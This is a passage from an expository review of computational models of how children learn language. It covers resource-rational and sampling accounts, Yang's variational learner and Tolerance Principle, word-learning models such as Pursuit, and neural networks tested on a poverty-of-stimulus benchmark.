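Yet modellers often find that their approximate programs run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that this is because the programs are run on an easier subset of problems. Suppose that 30 yes/no facts about a grammar form a chain, in which each fact bears directly only on the next. A learner can work along the chain and consider the four combinations for each of the 29 neighbouring pairs, 116 in all. If every fact bears on every other, the learner may have to consider all 1.07 billion combinations.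 *Tree width* measures how entangled a network of variables is. When it is small and each variable has only a few possible values, even exact inference is fast.

Perfors and colleagues' ideal learner benefited from the connections between grammatical rules, but the more the rules depend on one another, the harder it may be to find the best combination. A model that relies on these connections to make up for scarce data therefore needs evidence that they are not too complex for a child to use.

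Today's children do have one advantage, because earlier generations of children managed to learn every language they meet. A language with rules too entangled to learn would presumably have changed. Children therefore plausibly face only the easier problems, but a modeller still has to specify what makes them easier. The restriction might reflect general limits on computation or a constraint specific to language.

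The difficulty matters only when researchers use a rational model to predict what people will do, because they then assume that people can reach the right conclusion, or one close to it, in the time they have.

### Guessing with limited time

One response is to include the cost of thinking in the definition of a good inference. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that researchers start with the ideal solution to a problem, list the methods a brain could use to approximate it, and look for the method *h* that maximises

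E[value of the answer | h] − E[cost of time and effort | h]

where E is the average over the situations the person faces. As in Anderson's rational analysis, they then check the result against what people do. Nobody has to solve the equation in their head, because evolution and learning may already have supplied a good rule of thumb. For example, someone who wants to win at least five dollars might choose the second of seven gambles without looking at the other five, because it always pays more than that.

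Chater, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain*, suggest that the brain draws samples from memory or imagination and goes by what comes up, instead of calculating with probabilities. In the example of the two languages of 1,000 and 2,000 sentences, the small language has a probability of 0.91 after ten sentences. Each sample is therefore the small language 91% of the time and the large one otherwise, and the person gives whichever answer comes up more often.

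| Samples before answering | People who name the small language | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% |
| Unlimited (the ideal learner) | 100% | 91% |

On the sampling account, a person's answer may change from one occasion to the next without new evidence, whereas an ideal learner's would not. The account also predicts some well-known errors in judgment, such as *anchoring*, in which people's estimates stay too close to whatever number they started from. This would happen if each sample were a small change to the last one and people stopped after a few. Applied to grammar, the account suggests that a child might waver between two rules for a while, and that two children who had heard the same sentences might temporarily favour different rules.

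Resource rationality also predicts how many samples people should draw. Drawing three samples instead of one raises the chance of being right by only about five and a half percentage points. For someone who wants as many right answers per minute as possible, three samples are better than one only if the rest of each question takes at least 29 times as long as drawing a sample. The best policy is to draw one sample if the rest takes ten times as long, and three if it takes 60 times as long. Lengthening the pause between questions to move from the first case to the second should therefore raise the share of people who name the small language from 91% to 98%. It would not change the answers of an ideal learner or of someone who always drew the same number of samples. Edward Vul and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain why people's answers often match the probabilities.

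These calculations assume that drawing a sample takes little time or computation. That may be true when a learner is choosing between two languages, but getting even one fair sample from a vast space of grammars could take a very long search. Sampling therefore does not remove the difficulty that Kwisthout and colleagues describe. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that researchers have applied resource-rational models only to laboratory tasks with a simple, fully known structure, and that extending them to the real world will be challenging.

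Bowers and Davis's complaint about priors also applies to assumptions about how much time or effort thinking takes, since researchers could make any behaviour look rational by choosing those assumptions afterwards. If 91% of people name the small language, a modeller can assume that each sample takes a lot of time or effort, and if 98% do, that it takes little. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs warn that without "constraints on constraints" the approach may lead to just-so stories. They propose using one limit for all mental tasks, the amount of information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths reply that there are different kinds of limit, since lack of time is not the same as lack of memory. They require researchers either to base each assumed limit on evidence or to test it, though they admit that uncertainty about people's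 limits can make the models hard to falsify in practice.

As with priors, researchers need to test the costs on new behaviour. In the example, they could estimate the time per sample from one length of pause and then predict the answers at another. Such predictions can fail. In experiments where people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, researchers have worked out how much evidence someone should gather before answering to earn the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more. A modeller could make the theory fit by adding another cost, such as a dislike of mistakes, but would then need new data to show that this cost exists.

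### Whether a poor memory can help

In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport suggested that some limits on time and memory help children learn language. People who first encounter a language late in childhood end up knowing it less well than those who encounter it early, and Newport considered two explanations. Abilities specific to language might fade with age, or the growth of other mental abilities might interfere with learning it. The second explanation became known as the "less is more" hypothesis. Children can hold only small pieces of speech in mind, so they may analyse words and endings that adults would store as part of a longer whole.

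The word "unlocked" shows how this might work. It has three parts, "un", "lock" and "ed", and its meaning also has roughly three parts: reversing something, the lock, and the past. A learner who considers every combination of parts has seven candidate pieces of the word and seven of the meaning, which makes 49 pairings. A learner who can hold only one part of the word and one part of the meaning in mind has nine pairings, including the three correct ones. A small memory shortens the search here because words in the language happen to consist of small, regular pieces.

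More memory could harm a learner that has to search, but not an ideal learner, which considers every pairing and weighs them all correctly. A limit on memory would then act as an inductive bias, possibly an innate one, but not one specific to language.

The limit has to concern how much a child can think about at once, rather than how much it can store. At 17 bits per word, enough to distinguish about 131,000 words, 34 million words of speech would take up about 72 megabytes. Clark and Lappin note that the total speech a child hears is tiny compared with estimates of the brain's storage capacity. They see no good reason to give learners a severe storage limit, although children clearly do not memorise everything they hear.

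Recent support for the hypothesis comes from *The Effects of Cognitive Fatigue and Articulatory Suppression on Statistical Language Learning* (Smalle, Karantinou and Möttönen, 2026). University students listened to continuous speech made up of invented words, then tried to tell these words from others that had not occurred. Guessing would have given 50% correct. The researchers divided the students into two groups, using tests of memory for digits and of resistance to misleading cues. Before some sessions, the students did a demanding memory task designed to tire them.

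| | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores (24 people) | 70.4% correct | 75.2% correct |
| Lower test scores (19 people) | 76.3% correct | 71.9% correct |

When rested, the students with lower scores learned more. Tiredness helped only those with higher scores, and the decline in the lower-scoring group was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Smalle and colleagues had expected tiredness to help both groups. They suggest that learning needs a minimum of attention, and that the tiring task may have pushed the lower-scoring group below it. Other limits reduced learning, as when the students had to whisper while they listened and the rested low-scoring group fell from 76.3% to 62.3%. The study tested adults on picking out words, which is quite different from children learning grammar, and earlier research on memory and this kind of learning has produced mixed results.

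A review, *More is more in language learning* (2019), found little or no evidence that limited mental capacity helps. It links greater capacity to better learning of first and second languages, and reduced capacity to language disorders in childhood. If limited capacity helped without qualification, we might expect children with unusually poor memories to learn grammar unusually well. A defender can say that only moderate limits help, but then needs to specify in advance how much memory is too much or too little.

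Children's tendency to make irregular input more regular may be another case. In experiments by Hudson Kam and Newport, six-year-olds and adults learned an artificial language in which some elements varied unpredictably. Adults tended to reproduce the variation, while children tended to settle on one variant. Poor memory might explain this if children forget the rarer forms. But *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* cites other work in which memory limits did not necessarily make people more regular, and describes them as unlikely to be the main cause. Computer simulations give the hypothesis some support. In *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition* (2025), a language model whose memory limit was gradually relaxed learned syntax better than models with no limit or a fixed one.

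The review instead attributes children's success to their knowing less than adults, which leaves them more open-minded about what the rules might be. An English speaker learning Mandarin, for example, already has habits that get in the way. On this view, children benefit from considering more possibilities, not fewer as Newport proposed. But the decline with age that Newport described also appears in people who learn their *first* language late, such as deaf people who do not encounter a sign language until after the age of twelve. They have no earlier language to interfere, so prior knowledge of a language can't be the whole explanation. However, they have missed years of ordinary conversation, which might do lasting harm whatever the size of their memory.

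## Accounts of the steps by which children learn

Two learners with equally poor memories can learn very differently, depending on what they do with each sentence before forgetting it. Process models specify what the learner does, step by step. Researchers have proposed such models to explain how children choose between grammars, decide whether a rule has too many exceptions, work out what words mean, and stop misusing verbs.

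### Grammars that compete

Charles Yang's *variational learner* starts with all the grammars its innate parameters allow, each with a weight. When it hears a sentence, it picks a grammar with probability equal to that grammar's weight and tries to analyse the sentence with it. It then adjusts the weights and forgets the sentence. The adjustment rule comes from a model of simple learning that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in 1951. With two grammars, A and B, let p be the weight of A and γ the learning rate.

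- If the learner picks A and A can handle the sentence, p becomes p + γ(1 − p).
- If the learner picks A and A can't handle the sentence, p becomes (1 − γ)p.

The same rule applies to B, whose weight is always 1 − p. Suppose p is 0.50 and γ is 0.02. If the learner picks A and it succeeds, p rises to 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.50, or 0.51. If A fails, p falls to 0.49.

When only A can handle a sentence, p rises by the same amount whichever grammar the learner picks, because lowering B's weight raises A's. When both can handle it, the picked grammar gains weight, but these gains cancel out on average. So only sentences that one grammar can't handle push the weights in a particular direction. Pearl (2017), in *Modeling syntactic acquisition*, notes that researchers usually count these decisive sentences instead of running the model. At a learning rate of 0.02, it takes about 80 of them to raise the right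 grammar's weight from 0.50 to 0.90. Children should therefore learn a rule later when evidence for it is rarer, and Yang's cases fit this prediction.

| What the child learns | Example of decisive evidence | Share of input | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question words move to the front | "Who did you see?" | 25% | Before 20 months |
| Chinese can omit objects | "I not see" (meaning "I didn't see him") | 12% | Before 20 months |
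| Italian can omit subjects | "Who have seen?" (meaning "Who have you seen?") | 10% | Before 20 months |
| French verbs precede adverbs | "Jean sees often Marie" | 7% | 20 months |
| English requires subjects | "There's a penguin on the ice" | 1.2% | 3 years |
| German and Dutch verbs come second | "Penguins like I" | 1.2% | 3 years to 3 years 2 months |
| English does not repeat the question word in long questions | "Who do you think is on the ice?" | 0.2% | After 4 years |

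The order is right, although the table gives no exact ages for the first three cases. The timing is harder to explain. Even a child who hears little speech, about 25,000 utterances a month, would hear 80 sentences like "There's a penguin on the ice" in eight days. A lower learning rate could extend this to three years, but at that rate the last case in the table, for which evidence is six times rarer, would take 18 years. A defender could say that children start learning from such sentences only once they understand enough of them, but would then need independent evidence of when that happens.

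The model also explains some typical errors. According to Yang, English-speaking children leave out subjects for a long time because a grammar like that of Chinese keeps some of its weight until they have heard enough sentences that count against it. In the recordings of Adam that Yang analysed, questions without a subject were nearly always like "Where going?" and hardly ever asked about an object, as "Who hitting?" would. Chinese restricts the omission of subjects in a similar way. Julie Legate and Yang later used the model to explain why children make errors like "Papa have it" more often in some languages than in others. Spanish verb endings constantly show children that the language marks tense and person, while English verbs often have no ending.

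Some of the model's weaknesses appear only when one follows the weights over many sentences. In an example of Pearl's, 30% of sentences count for the right grammar and 5% against it, so the weight of the right grammar settles at around 30/35, or 0.86. The learner would therefore go on using the wrong grammar about one time in seven, although Pearl concludes that it would adopt the right one. With many parameters, the learner also penalises correct settings, because it lowers the weight of every setting in a combination that fails on a sentence.

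Janet Fodor and William Sakas address the problem of blame with a learner that notices where in a sentence more than one analysis is possible. Pearl shows that "I saw penguins" has seven analyses even if only three parameters are open. Fodor and Sakas tested versions of their learner on 3,072 artificial languages defined by 13 parameters. They found that a learner that waits for completely unambiguous evidence before setting a parameter may never set it. Such a learner needs further biases, such as default settings or a fixed order for setting parameters.

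An ideal learner has the opposite problem, because it would learn much faster than children do. Suppose sentences like "There's a penguin on the ice" make up 1.2% of what people say if English requires subjects, but only 0.1%, as slips, if it does not. Each such sentence then favours the right grammar by 12 to 1, and a child hears about ten a day even at the lowest rate. An ideal learner would be practically certain within a day. The rational model shows that children hear ample evidence, but it does not explain why they need three years.

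Rational modellers have an alternative to innate parameters. Pearl describes a Bayesian learner with hypotheses at two levels. It learns from "see the penguin" that verbs come before their objects, and from "could see" that auxiliaries come before verbs. Both support the more general hypothesis that the main word of a phrase comes first. The learner can then work out that "penguins on icebergs" is about penguins, even if it has never heard a phrase of that kind. The general hypothesis serves the same function as a parameter, but children may or may not be born with it.

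### When a rule has too many exceptions

A child who says "goed" has a rule for the past tense but has not applied one of its exceptions. In *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (2016), Yang proposed the *Tolerance Principle*, which limits how many exceptions a rule can have before children stop using it for new words. The proposed limit is N / ln N, where N is the number of words the rule could apply to. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so a rule that could apply to 100 words can have up to 21 exceptions.

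Yang derived this limit by comparing how long a speaker takes to find the right form of a word with and without the rule.

1. With the rule, the speaker first goes through a list of the *e* exceptions, from the most to the least frequent. If the word isn't there, the speaker applies the rule. A regular word therefore always takes *e* steps.
2. Without the rule, the speaker goes through a list of all N words in order of frequency.
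3. Yang assumes that the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The average search through a list of n words then takes about n / ln n steps.
4. If exceptions account for a share *e*/N of the words people use, the average time with the rule is (e/N) × (e / ln e) + (1 − e/N) × e. The rule is worth having if this is no more than N / ln N.

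For large vocabularies, the highest *e* that meets this condition approaches N / ln N, which allows 21 exceptions among 100 words. Summing the frequencies exactly instead of using logarithms gives an average of 17.8 steps with 21 exceptions, compared with 19.3 without a rule. The rule stops saving time only at 24 exceptions, so the formula is slightly too strict.

The limit is 4 exceptions for 10 words, 21 for 100 and 144 for 1,000. It falls from 40% of the vocabulary to about 14%, so a child with a small vocabulary can form a rule despite a higher proportion of exceptions. This bases Newport's "less is more" idea on how few words children know rather than on how little they can hold in mind.

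Yang applied the principle to Adam, who made his first error of the "goed" type just before he turned three, when he asked "What dat feeled like?" By then Adam had used about 300 verbs in the recordings, 57 of them irregular. The limit for 300 verbs is about 53 exceptions. Yang attributes the small excess to regular verbs that Adam knew but did not use in the recordings, since regular verbs tend to be rarer.

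Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Newport (2016) taught children between five and seven the plurals of nine made-up nouns. Under Yang's tolerance principle, a rule covering nine nouns can have at most four exceptions. One group learned five nouns that shared an ending and four that each had their own. Another group learned three with the shared ending and six exceptions. Children in the first group gave almost every new noun the shared ending, while those in the second did not use it consistently. An ideal learner with a flat prior would show a much smaller difference, expecting a new noun to take the shared ending with a probability of 6/11 in the first group and 4/11 in the second. But a learner with a bias towards regularity would also exaggerate the difference. Comparing four exceptions with five would be a better test, because the principle predicts an abrupt change there.

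The derivation is the weakest part of the theory. It treats exceptions as no more frequent than other words, but irregular verbs such as "go" and "come" are among the most frequent in English. If the exceptions are the most frequent words, a speaker with the rule finds them as quickly as a speaker without it, and finds regular words no later. The rule would then be worth having however many exceptions there were. Critics also doubt that people search their vocabulary one word at a time. And the predictions depend on how one groups the words. When no single rule has few enough exceptions, as with German plurals, Yang lets the child divide the nouns by gender and other properties and look for a rule in each group.

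The principle itself is partly rational, since children who follow it choose the faster system, much as learners in resource-rational models weigh answers against the effort of reaching them. Timothy O'Donnell's *Productivity and Reuse in Language* (2015) offers a Bayesian rival, in which the learner infers from what it hears which forms to store whole and which to build from parts. Unlike Yang's learner, which either has a rule or does not, this one can be more or less confident in a rule.

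### Guessing what a word means

Someone who hears "zud" while looking at a bear, a door, a hand, a dog and a ball can't tell which of them it refers to. If a bear is there every time they hear the word and the other things are only there sometimes, they could work out the answer by comparing occasions. In a 2007 experiment by Chen Yu and Linda Smith, adults saw two, three or four strange objects at a time and heard a made-up name for each, but weren't told which name belonged to which object. After hearing each name six times, they had to pick the right object out of four. They were right 89% of the time if they had seen two objects at a time, 76% with three and 53% with four. Yu and Smith concluded that people keep track of several possible meanings for each word.

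Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013), in *Propose but verify*, argue that people keep only one possible meaning for a word at a time. On first hearing a word, the learner guesses a meaning and forgets the alternatives. The next time the learner hears it, they keep the guess if the object they guessed is there and otherwise make a new guess from whatever is in view.

In the first experiment, fifteen students heard twelve made-up words five times each. Each time, they saw five pictures and clicked on the one they thought the word meant. The group improved gradually. But after clicking on the wrong picture for a word, students were right only about 21% of the time when they next heard it, which is no better than guessing, although the right object had been on the screen both times. After a right answer, they were right again about 47% of the time. Their eye movements also showed no sign that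 they remembered the right object after a wrong answer, since they looked at it no more than at another object.

A group can improve gradually even when each person in it learns suddenly. Suppose everyone guesses at random among five pictures, never forgets a right guess, and guesses at random among all five again after a wrong one. The share of people who are right would rise from 20% to 36%, 49%, 59% and 67% over five occasions.

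Making the task easier changed little. In a second experiment, with 29 students, one of the five occasions showed only two pictures, and students who chose the wrong one were still at chance the next time. In a third, 63 students saw two pictures on at least the first two occasions. After a wrong choice they stayed close to 50% correct, although they did slightly better on two of the four occasions the researchers could test. *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* had reported that people who watched muted videos of parents talking to their children also tended to keep a single meaning.

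A learner this forgetful would have trouble outside the laboratory. A child who had correctly guessed that "bat" means a baseball bat would drop that meaning on first hearing the word used for the animal at the zoo. Stevens, Gleitman and colleagues (2017), in *The Pursuit of Word Meanings*, therefore developed a more robust version called Pursuit. It uses nearly the same adjustment rule as Yang's variational learner, and the same learning rate of 0.02.

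1. For a new word, the learner picks the object in view that is least likely to have a name already, and gives that meaning a score of 0.02.
2. When the word comes up again, the learner checks only the meaning with the highest score. If the object is there, the score *s* rises to s + 0.02 × (1 − s), and the learner ignores everything else in view.
3. If the object is absent, the score falls to 0.98 × s, and the learner rewards one object in view, chosen at random.
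4. Once a meaning has a large enough share of the word's total score, the learner adds it to its vocabulary.

Suppose a learner takes "mipen" to mean "elephant", and elephants are present on the first, second, third and fifth occasions. The score for "elephant" rises from 0.02 to 0.059 over the first three occasions. On the fourth it dips to 0.058, and the learner also gives "cat" a score of 0.02. On the fifth it rises to 0.076, which is about 79% of the total. With propose but verify, the learner would have forgotten "elephant" on the fourth occasion and might have come to believe that "mipen" means "cat".

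Stevens and colleagues compared these models with one that tracks every possible meaning, using simulated versions of Yu and Smith's experiment.

| Objects at a time | People | Propose but verify | Pursuit | Model that tracks every meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 96% | 99% |
| 3 | 76% | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| 4 | 53% | 54% | 71% | 98% |

The model that tracks everything learns too well to describe people, though Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that limiting its memory could bring it closer to them. An experiment by Judith Koehne and colleagues favours Pursuit over propose but verify. One object was present all six times people heard a word, and another only three times. The researchers then left the first object out of the final test, in which people chose among eight objects. People who had picked the second object at some point chose it 41 to 47% of the time, depending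 on the order of the occasions, even if it had been absent on the last one. Those who had never picked it were at chance. Pursuit predicts this because it keeps rejected meanings but never records those it did not try. Even so, in simulations of the first experiment by Trueswell and colleagues, Pursuit followed a right answer with another 80% of the time, while people did so 47% of the time.

A model that ignores most of the evidence can learn from real speech about as well as one that tracks every meaning. Stevens and colleagues ran the models on videos of mothers playing with their infants and gave each a score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of its meanings that were correct with the share of the correct meanings it found. On videos they had not used to tune the models, Pursuit scored 0.35, two models that track every meaning scored 0.33 and 0.32, and propose but verify scored 0.06.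 In artificial scenes with three objects, where the right one was always present, tracking every meaning worked better, scoring 0.71 against 0.45 for Pursuit. With fifteen objects, and the right one present 80% of the time, Pursuit scored 0.31 and tracking every meaning scored 0.09. When scenes are crowded, tracking every meaning spreads the learner's belief over too many candidates.

Yurovsky and Frank (2014) gave the rational modellers' reply in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*. They suspected that earlier experiments disagreed because some were harder than others. In an online experiment, 1,196 adults heard eight words twice each, with two, three, four or eight objects in view and different numbers of trials between the two hearings. The second time, the only familiar object was either the one the person had chosen or one they had passed over. People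 did better than chance in both cases, even with eight objects, so they had remembered more than their own guess, though they remembered their guess much better.

A second experiment, with 803 adults, checked that people had not just picked whichever object looked familiar. When an object they had previously passed over appeared with a new word, they chose it less often than when it appeared with its original word, so they had remembered which word went with it.

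Yurovsky and Frank started with a Bayesian model of word learning and added two limits. The learner gives a share σ of its attention to its guess and divides the rest equally among the other objects, and its memories fade with time. If σ is 1, the learner tracks a single meaning, and if all objects get equal shares, it tracks them all. The best estimate of σ was about 0.6. When there are two objects, the other object therefore gets 40% of the learner's attention, but when there are eight, each of the other seven gets less than 6%. This model accounted for 95% of the variation in the first experiment, compared with 83% for tracking one meaning and 33% for tracking all of them equally. With the same settings, it also predicted the second experiment almost perfectly. The model does not explain why people divide their attention this way.

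Children may be closer to the single-guess extreme. Stevens and colleagues cite an experiment in which two- and three-year-olds showed no memory of the object they had passed over, even with only two objects to choose from and two trials in between. Wang, Luo and Li, in *Four‐ and six‐year‐old children track a single meaning*, report similar results when it is clear what a word refers to. Yurovsky and Frank can account for this without assuming a different kind of learning, since a two-object scene may be as demanding for a small child as a crowded one is for an adult. The dispute continues, and *Unlearning Incorrect Associations in Word Learning* (2025) treats how far learners keep several associations for one word as a critical issue.

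Learners may also revise a guess rather than discard it. In a pilot experiment for *Slow mapping words as incremental meaning refinement* (2024), adults learned made-up kinship terms from examples in a family tree. Their successive hypotheses seemed to be edited versions of one another. The order of the examples, which would make no difference to an ideal learner, had mixed effects.

### Learning verb by verb

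In the psychologist Michael Tomasello's *usage-based* account, children start without any grammar. They first learn particular phrases, such as "more juice" and "more milk", and then notice what these have in common, which gives them a pattern like "more [thing]". In a diary of his daughter's speech, published in 1992, Tomasello found that she used many verbs in only one kind of sentence, even when she used other verbs more flexibly. Ben Ambridge and Elena Lieven, among others, have developed this approach and tested it against nativist theories.

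In a 1999 experiment, Nameera Akhtar taught children new verbs in word orders that English does not use, such as "Ernie the cow tamming". Four-year-olds usually corrected the order when they used the verb themselves, but two- and three-year-olds often copied it. The younger children rarely copied these orders with verbs they already knew. This suggests that they knew the English order for particular verbs but did not yet have a firm rule for verbs in general.

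Limited use of a word is weaker evidence. Researchers had noticed that young children say many nouns only with "a" or only with "the", as if they had learned each combination separately. Yang pointed out in 2013 that this would happen even if a child had a fully general rule. A noun that occurs once in a recording can't occur with both words, and one that occurs twice has at most an even chance. He found that the children he studied combined nouns with both words about as often as a general rule predicts. Stephan Meylan, Michael Frank and colleagues replied in 2017 with a Bayesian model that estimates how general a child's rule is. For the child with the densest recordings, they estimated that the rule was not very general at first but rapidly became more general later.

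Children who generalise a pattern also have to learn where it doesn't apply. Melissa Bowerman recorded her daughter saying "Don't giggle me", which treats "giggle" like "tickle". Usage-based theorists propose two ways children could learn to avoid such errors. With *entrenchment*, every use of "giggle" in other kinds of sentences makes "\*giggle me" less acceptable. With *pre-emption*, only sentences that express the same meaning in another way, such as "Don't make me giggle", have this effect.

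Ambridge, Julian Pine and colleagues tested entrenchment in 2008. They asked children aged five to six and nine to ten, as well as adults, to rate sentences in which someone "laughed", "giggled", "disappeared" or "vanished" another person or thing. All three age groups objected most to errors with frequent verbs like "laugh", less to those with rarer verbs like "giggle", and least to those with made-up verbs. Meaning also affected the ratings, as participants were especially reluctant to accept such sentences with verbs for expressing emotion, perhaps because nobody can directly make another person laugh.

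A rational modeller treats both entrenchment and pre-emption as learning from indirect negative evidence. Suppose that, if English allowed "\*The magician disappeared the rabbit", speakers would choose it half the time when they wanted to express that meaning. Each "The magician made the rabbit disappear" is then twice as likely if the other form is banned as if it is allowed. An ordinary sentence such as "The rabbit disappeared" tells the learner much less. If the forbidden form would make up 1% of all uses of the verb, it takes 69 ordinary sentences to provide as much evidence as one "made the rabbit disappear" sentence. This calculation explains why both kinds of evidence should help and why pre-emption should be stronger per sentence. The usage-based account does not derive these predictions.

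But after 1,000 ordinary sentences, the same learner would favour the ban by about 23,000 to 1. Adults have heard both "laugh" and "giggle" many times, so an ideal learner of their age should be practically certain about both. Yet the adults in the experiment objected more to errors with "laugh" than to errors with "giggle". A process in which each use strengthens a memory fits this result better than one that stops once the learner is certain.

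### What the steps add, and what they leave unexplained

Ideal learners can explain some of the order in which children learn things, because they also take longer to learn things when evidence is rarer. They are less able to explain errors that appear after a child has had plenty of evidence. Many children say "went" correctly before they start to say "goed", although they keep hearing "went". On Yang's account, children start to make this error once they have a rule for regular verbs, which they apply to "go" when they sometimes fail to retrieve "went".

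Accounts of the steps by which children learn also explain differences between children more easily. Two children who use propose but verify may disagree after hearing the same sentences because one happened to guess the elephant and the other the cat, whereas two ideal learners with the same prior would always agree. Not every difference needs such an explanation, since children hear different speech, which would make ideal learners differ too.

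A list of the steps a learner takes doesn't explain why they lead to the right answer. The variational learner works because sentences that count against the right grammar are rarer than those that count against its rivals. Pursuit works when the right object is usually in view, and nearly always fails when that object is present only 20% of the time. Establishing such facts takes an analysis of the evidence, which rational models provide. Stevens and colleagues suggest why tracking fewer meanings can help, but leave a systematic comparison of the two kinds of model to future research. As Pearl points out, a process model that behaves like children shows one way they could learn, but other procedures might produce the same behaviour.

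### Nativists and empiricists on both sides

The choice between rational and process models does not settle the dispute over innateness, because nativists and empiricists have proposed models of both kinds.

| | With innate biases specific to language | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational models** | A Bayesian learner whose prior gives high values to grammars like those of human languages, as in Chomsky's 1965 proposal | Chater and Vitányi's learner, which considers every computer program |
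| **Process models** | The variational learner; Fodor and Sakas's learner | Tomasello's usage-based account; Clark and Eyraud's algorithm |

The mathematics of learning is just as neutral. Yang took the variational learner's adjustment rule from research unrelated to grammar, and Pursuit uses almost the same rule to learn words without any innate parameters. The variational learner is nativist because of the set of grammars whose weights it adjusts. Bayes' rule can likewise operate on two finished grammars or on programs built from general operations. Proving that children learn by adjusting weights one sentence at a time would therefore not show whether they were born with the grammars being weighted.

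## Neural networks as a test of the argument

A neural network also learns by adjusting weights, but no grammars are attached to them. The weights are millions of numbers that turn the words so far into a probability for each possible next word, and they start out random. After each batch of text, the training program changes every number slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual words more probable. Researchers call a network that learns from text in this way a *language model*. For a text of n words, training reduces

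loss = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the word in position i. The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode a word using the network's predictions, which is one of the two parts of a description length. The other part, the number of bits needed to state the grammar, does not appear in the formula. A network may still favour simple rules, but any such preference comes from its design and training.

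These networks start without nouns, phrases or grammatical parameters. The same designs work on images and protein sequences, so any biases they have are probably not specific to language. Premise 4 of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that no learner without linguistic biases could acquire the structural rule for questions from what children hear. If one of these networks learned the rule from that input, it would refute the premise, even if children learn quite differently.

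A network's failure would show much less than its success. If an ideal learner can't find a rule, the cause must be either the evidence or the learner's own biases. A network can also fail because it is too small, it trained for too long or not long enough, or its random starting values led to a poor set of weights. Nativists can argue only that the more kinds of network fail, the less likely another kind is to succeed.

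The networks must also learn from a realistic amount of text. OpenAI's large model GPT-5.4 chose the correct sentence over 90% of the time in every part of a test that Yang and colleagues devised. But such models are trained on far more words than any child hears, so their success is weak evidence about what a child could learn from a few million words.

### Four phenomena and ten million words

For their benchmark, POSH-Bench, Yang and colleagues trained networks on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The first three amounts roughly span the estimates of what a child hears by the age of five. In these collections, about three quarters of the text is transcribed speech, and the rest is simple writing, some of it by a large language model. From all but the largest collection, the researchers removed every sentence they classed as direct evidence about island constraints, auxiliary fronting,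 binding or "wanna", so networks trained on the smaller collections had to rely on indirect evidence.

The test has 4,500 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical in each pair. A network gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a lower *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss. Guessing would score 50%.

The researchers compared two designs. A *transformer*, the design behind today's large models, can use any earlier word in a passage to predict the next one. An *LSTM* reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. For comparison, they tested a program that only counts sequences of up to five words.

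| Learner and words of training text | Islands | Questions | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 10 million | 68% | 56% | 53% | 78% |
| Transformer, 30 million | 72% | 55% | 58% | 70% |
| Transformer, 50 million | 72% | 54% | 65% | 85% |
| Transformer, 100 million (unfiltered) | 82% | 52% | 73% | 92% |
| LSTM, 10 million | 75% | 53% | 50% | 65% |
| LSTM, 100 million (unfiltered) | 83% | 45% | 76% | 82% |
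| Five-word counts, 10 million | 58% | 61% | 45% | 77% |
| Five-word counts, 100 million (unfiltered) | 64% | 58% | 43% | 74% |

Scores a little above 50% reflect little knowledge. A transformer that knew the answer to 36% of the island pairs and guessed the rest would score 68%. To match the other scores at 10 million words, it would need to know about 11% of the answers on questions, 6% on binding and 55% on "wanna". With 1,500 pairs of questions, a score of 56% is too far above 50% to be luck, but a learner that had acquired the structural rule should do far better.

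Counts of five-word sequences are a harder baseline to beat than guessing. A program that only counts short sequences cannot represent a phrase of unlimited length, yet it beat the transformer on questions and nearly equalled it on "wanna" at 10 million words. The transformer's scores on those two phenomena are therefore no evidence that it had learned anything about structure. Its leads on islands and, with more text, on binding are more impressive.

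Counting word sequences can identify the correct question for reasons that have nothing to do with phrases. "Who is" is common partly because English also uses "who" to ask questions, as in "Who is that?", so counts favour "the man who is tall" over "\*the man who tall". Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen reported in 2005 that simple word statistics picked the right questions, but Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues found in 2008 that this success did not extend to other types of question.

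Some of the test sentences also make the results hard to interpret. One kind of pair contrasts "Will the man who did read the book leave?" with "\*Did the man who read the book will leave?" The correct question contains "who did read", which people rarely say except for emphasis, so a network could have learned the rule and still assign the sentence a low probability. In the "wanna" test, a typical pair is "When do you wanna laugh?" and "\*Who do you wanna laugh?" A network could choose correctly just because "who" rarely occurs with "laugh", but it would then also assign a low probability to "Who do you want to laugh?", which is grammatical.

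Surprisingly, the decisive sentences did not help the transformer trained on 10 million words. When Yang and colleagues put them back at their natural rate, its score on questions went from 56% to 55%, its score on islands stayed at 68%, and its score on "wanna" fell from 78% to 65%. The researchers suggest that removing complicated questions makes the remaining text simpler and raises the share of questions that contain "wanna". Pullum and Scholz disagreed with Legate and Charles Yang about how many decisive questions the input contains, but for these learners, at least, the number hardly matters.

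The kind of text mattered more. Networks trained on Wikipedia did badly on "wanna", a word that appears in only 0.011% of the sentences in the largest Wikipedia collection. Yang and colleagues write that child-like text was also better for questions, but their table shows the reverse. Transformers trained on Wikipedia scored 59 to 61% on questions, ahead of those trained on child-like text at every size, and the same was true of the LSTMs.

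### Adding a bias

If networks learn too little from 10 million words, they may lack a bias that children have. Yang and colleagues tested three such biases in small transformers, using the filtered collection of 10 million words.

Networks in one group were first trained on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a closing partner, to encourage a weak preference for nested structure. In a second group, training steered the network's attention towards words that are close together in the sentence's grammatical tree. A third group began with a strong preference for recent words, which gradually faded, as a child's memory limits do according to the "less is more" hypothesis.

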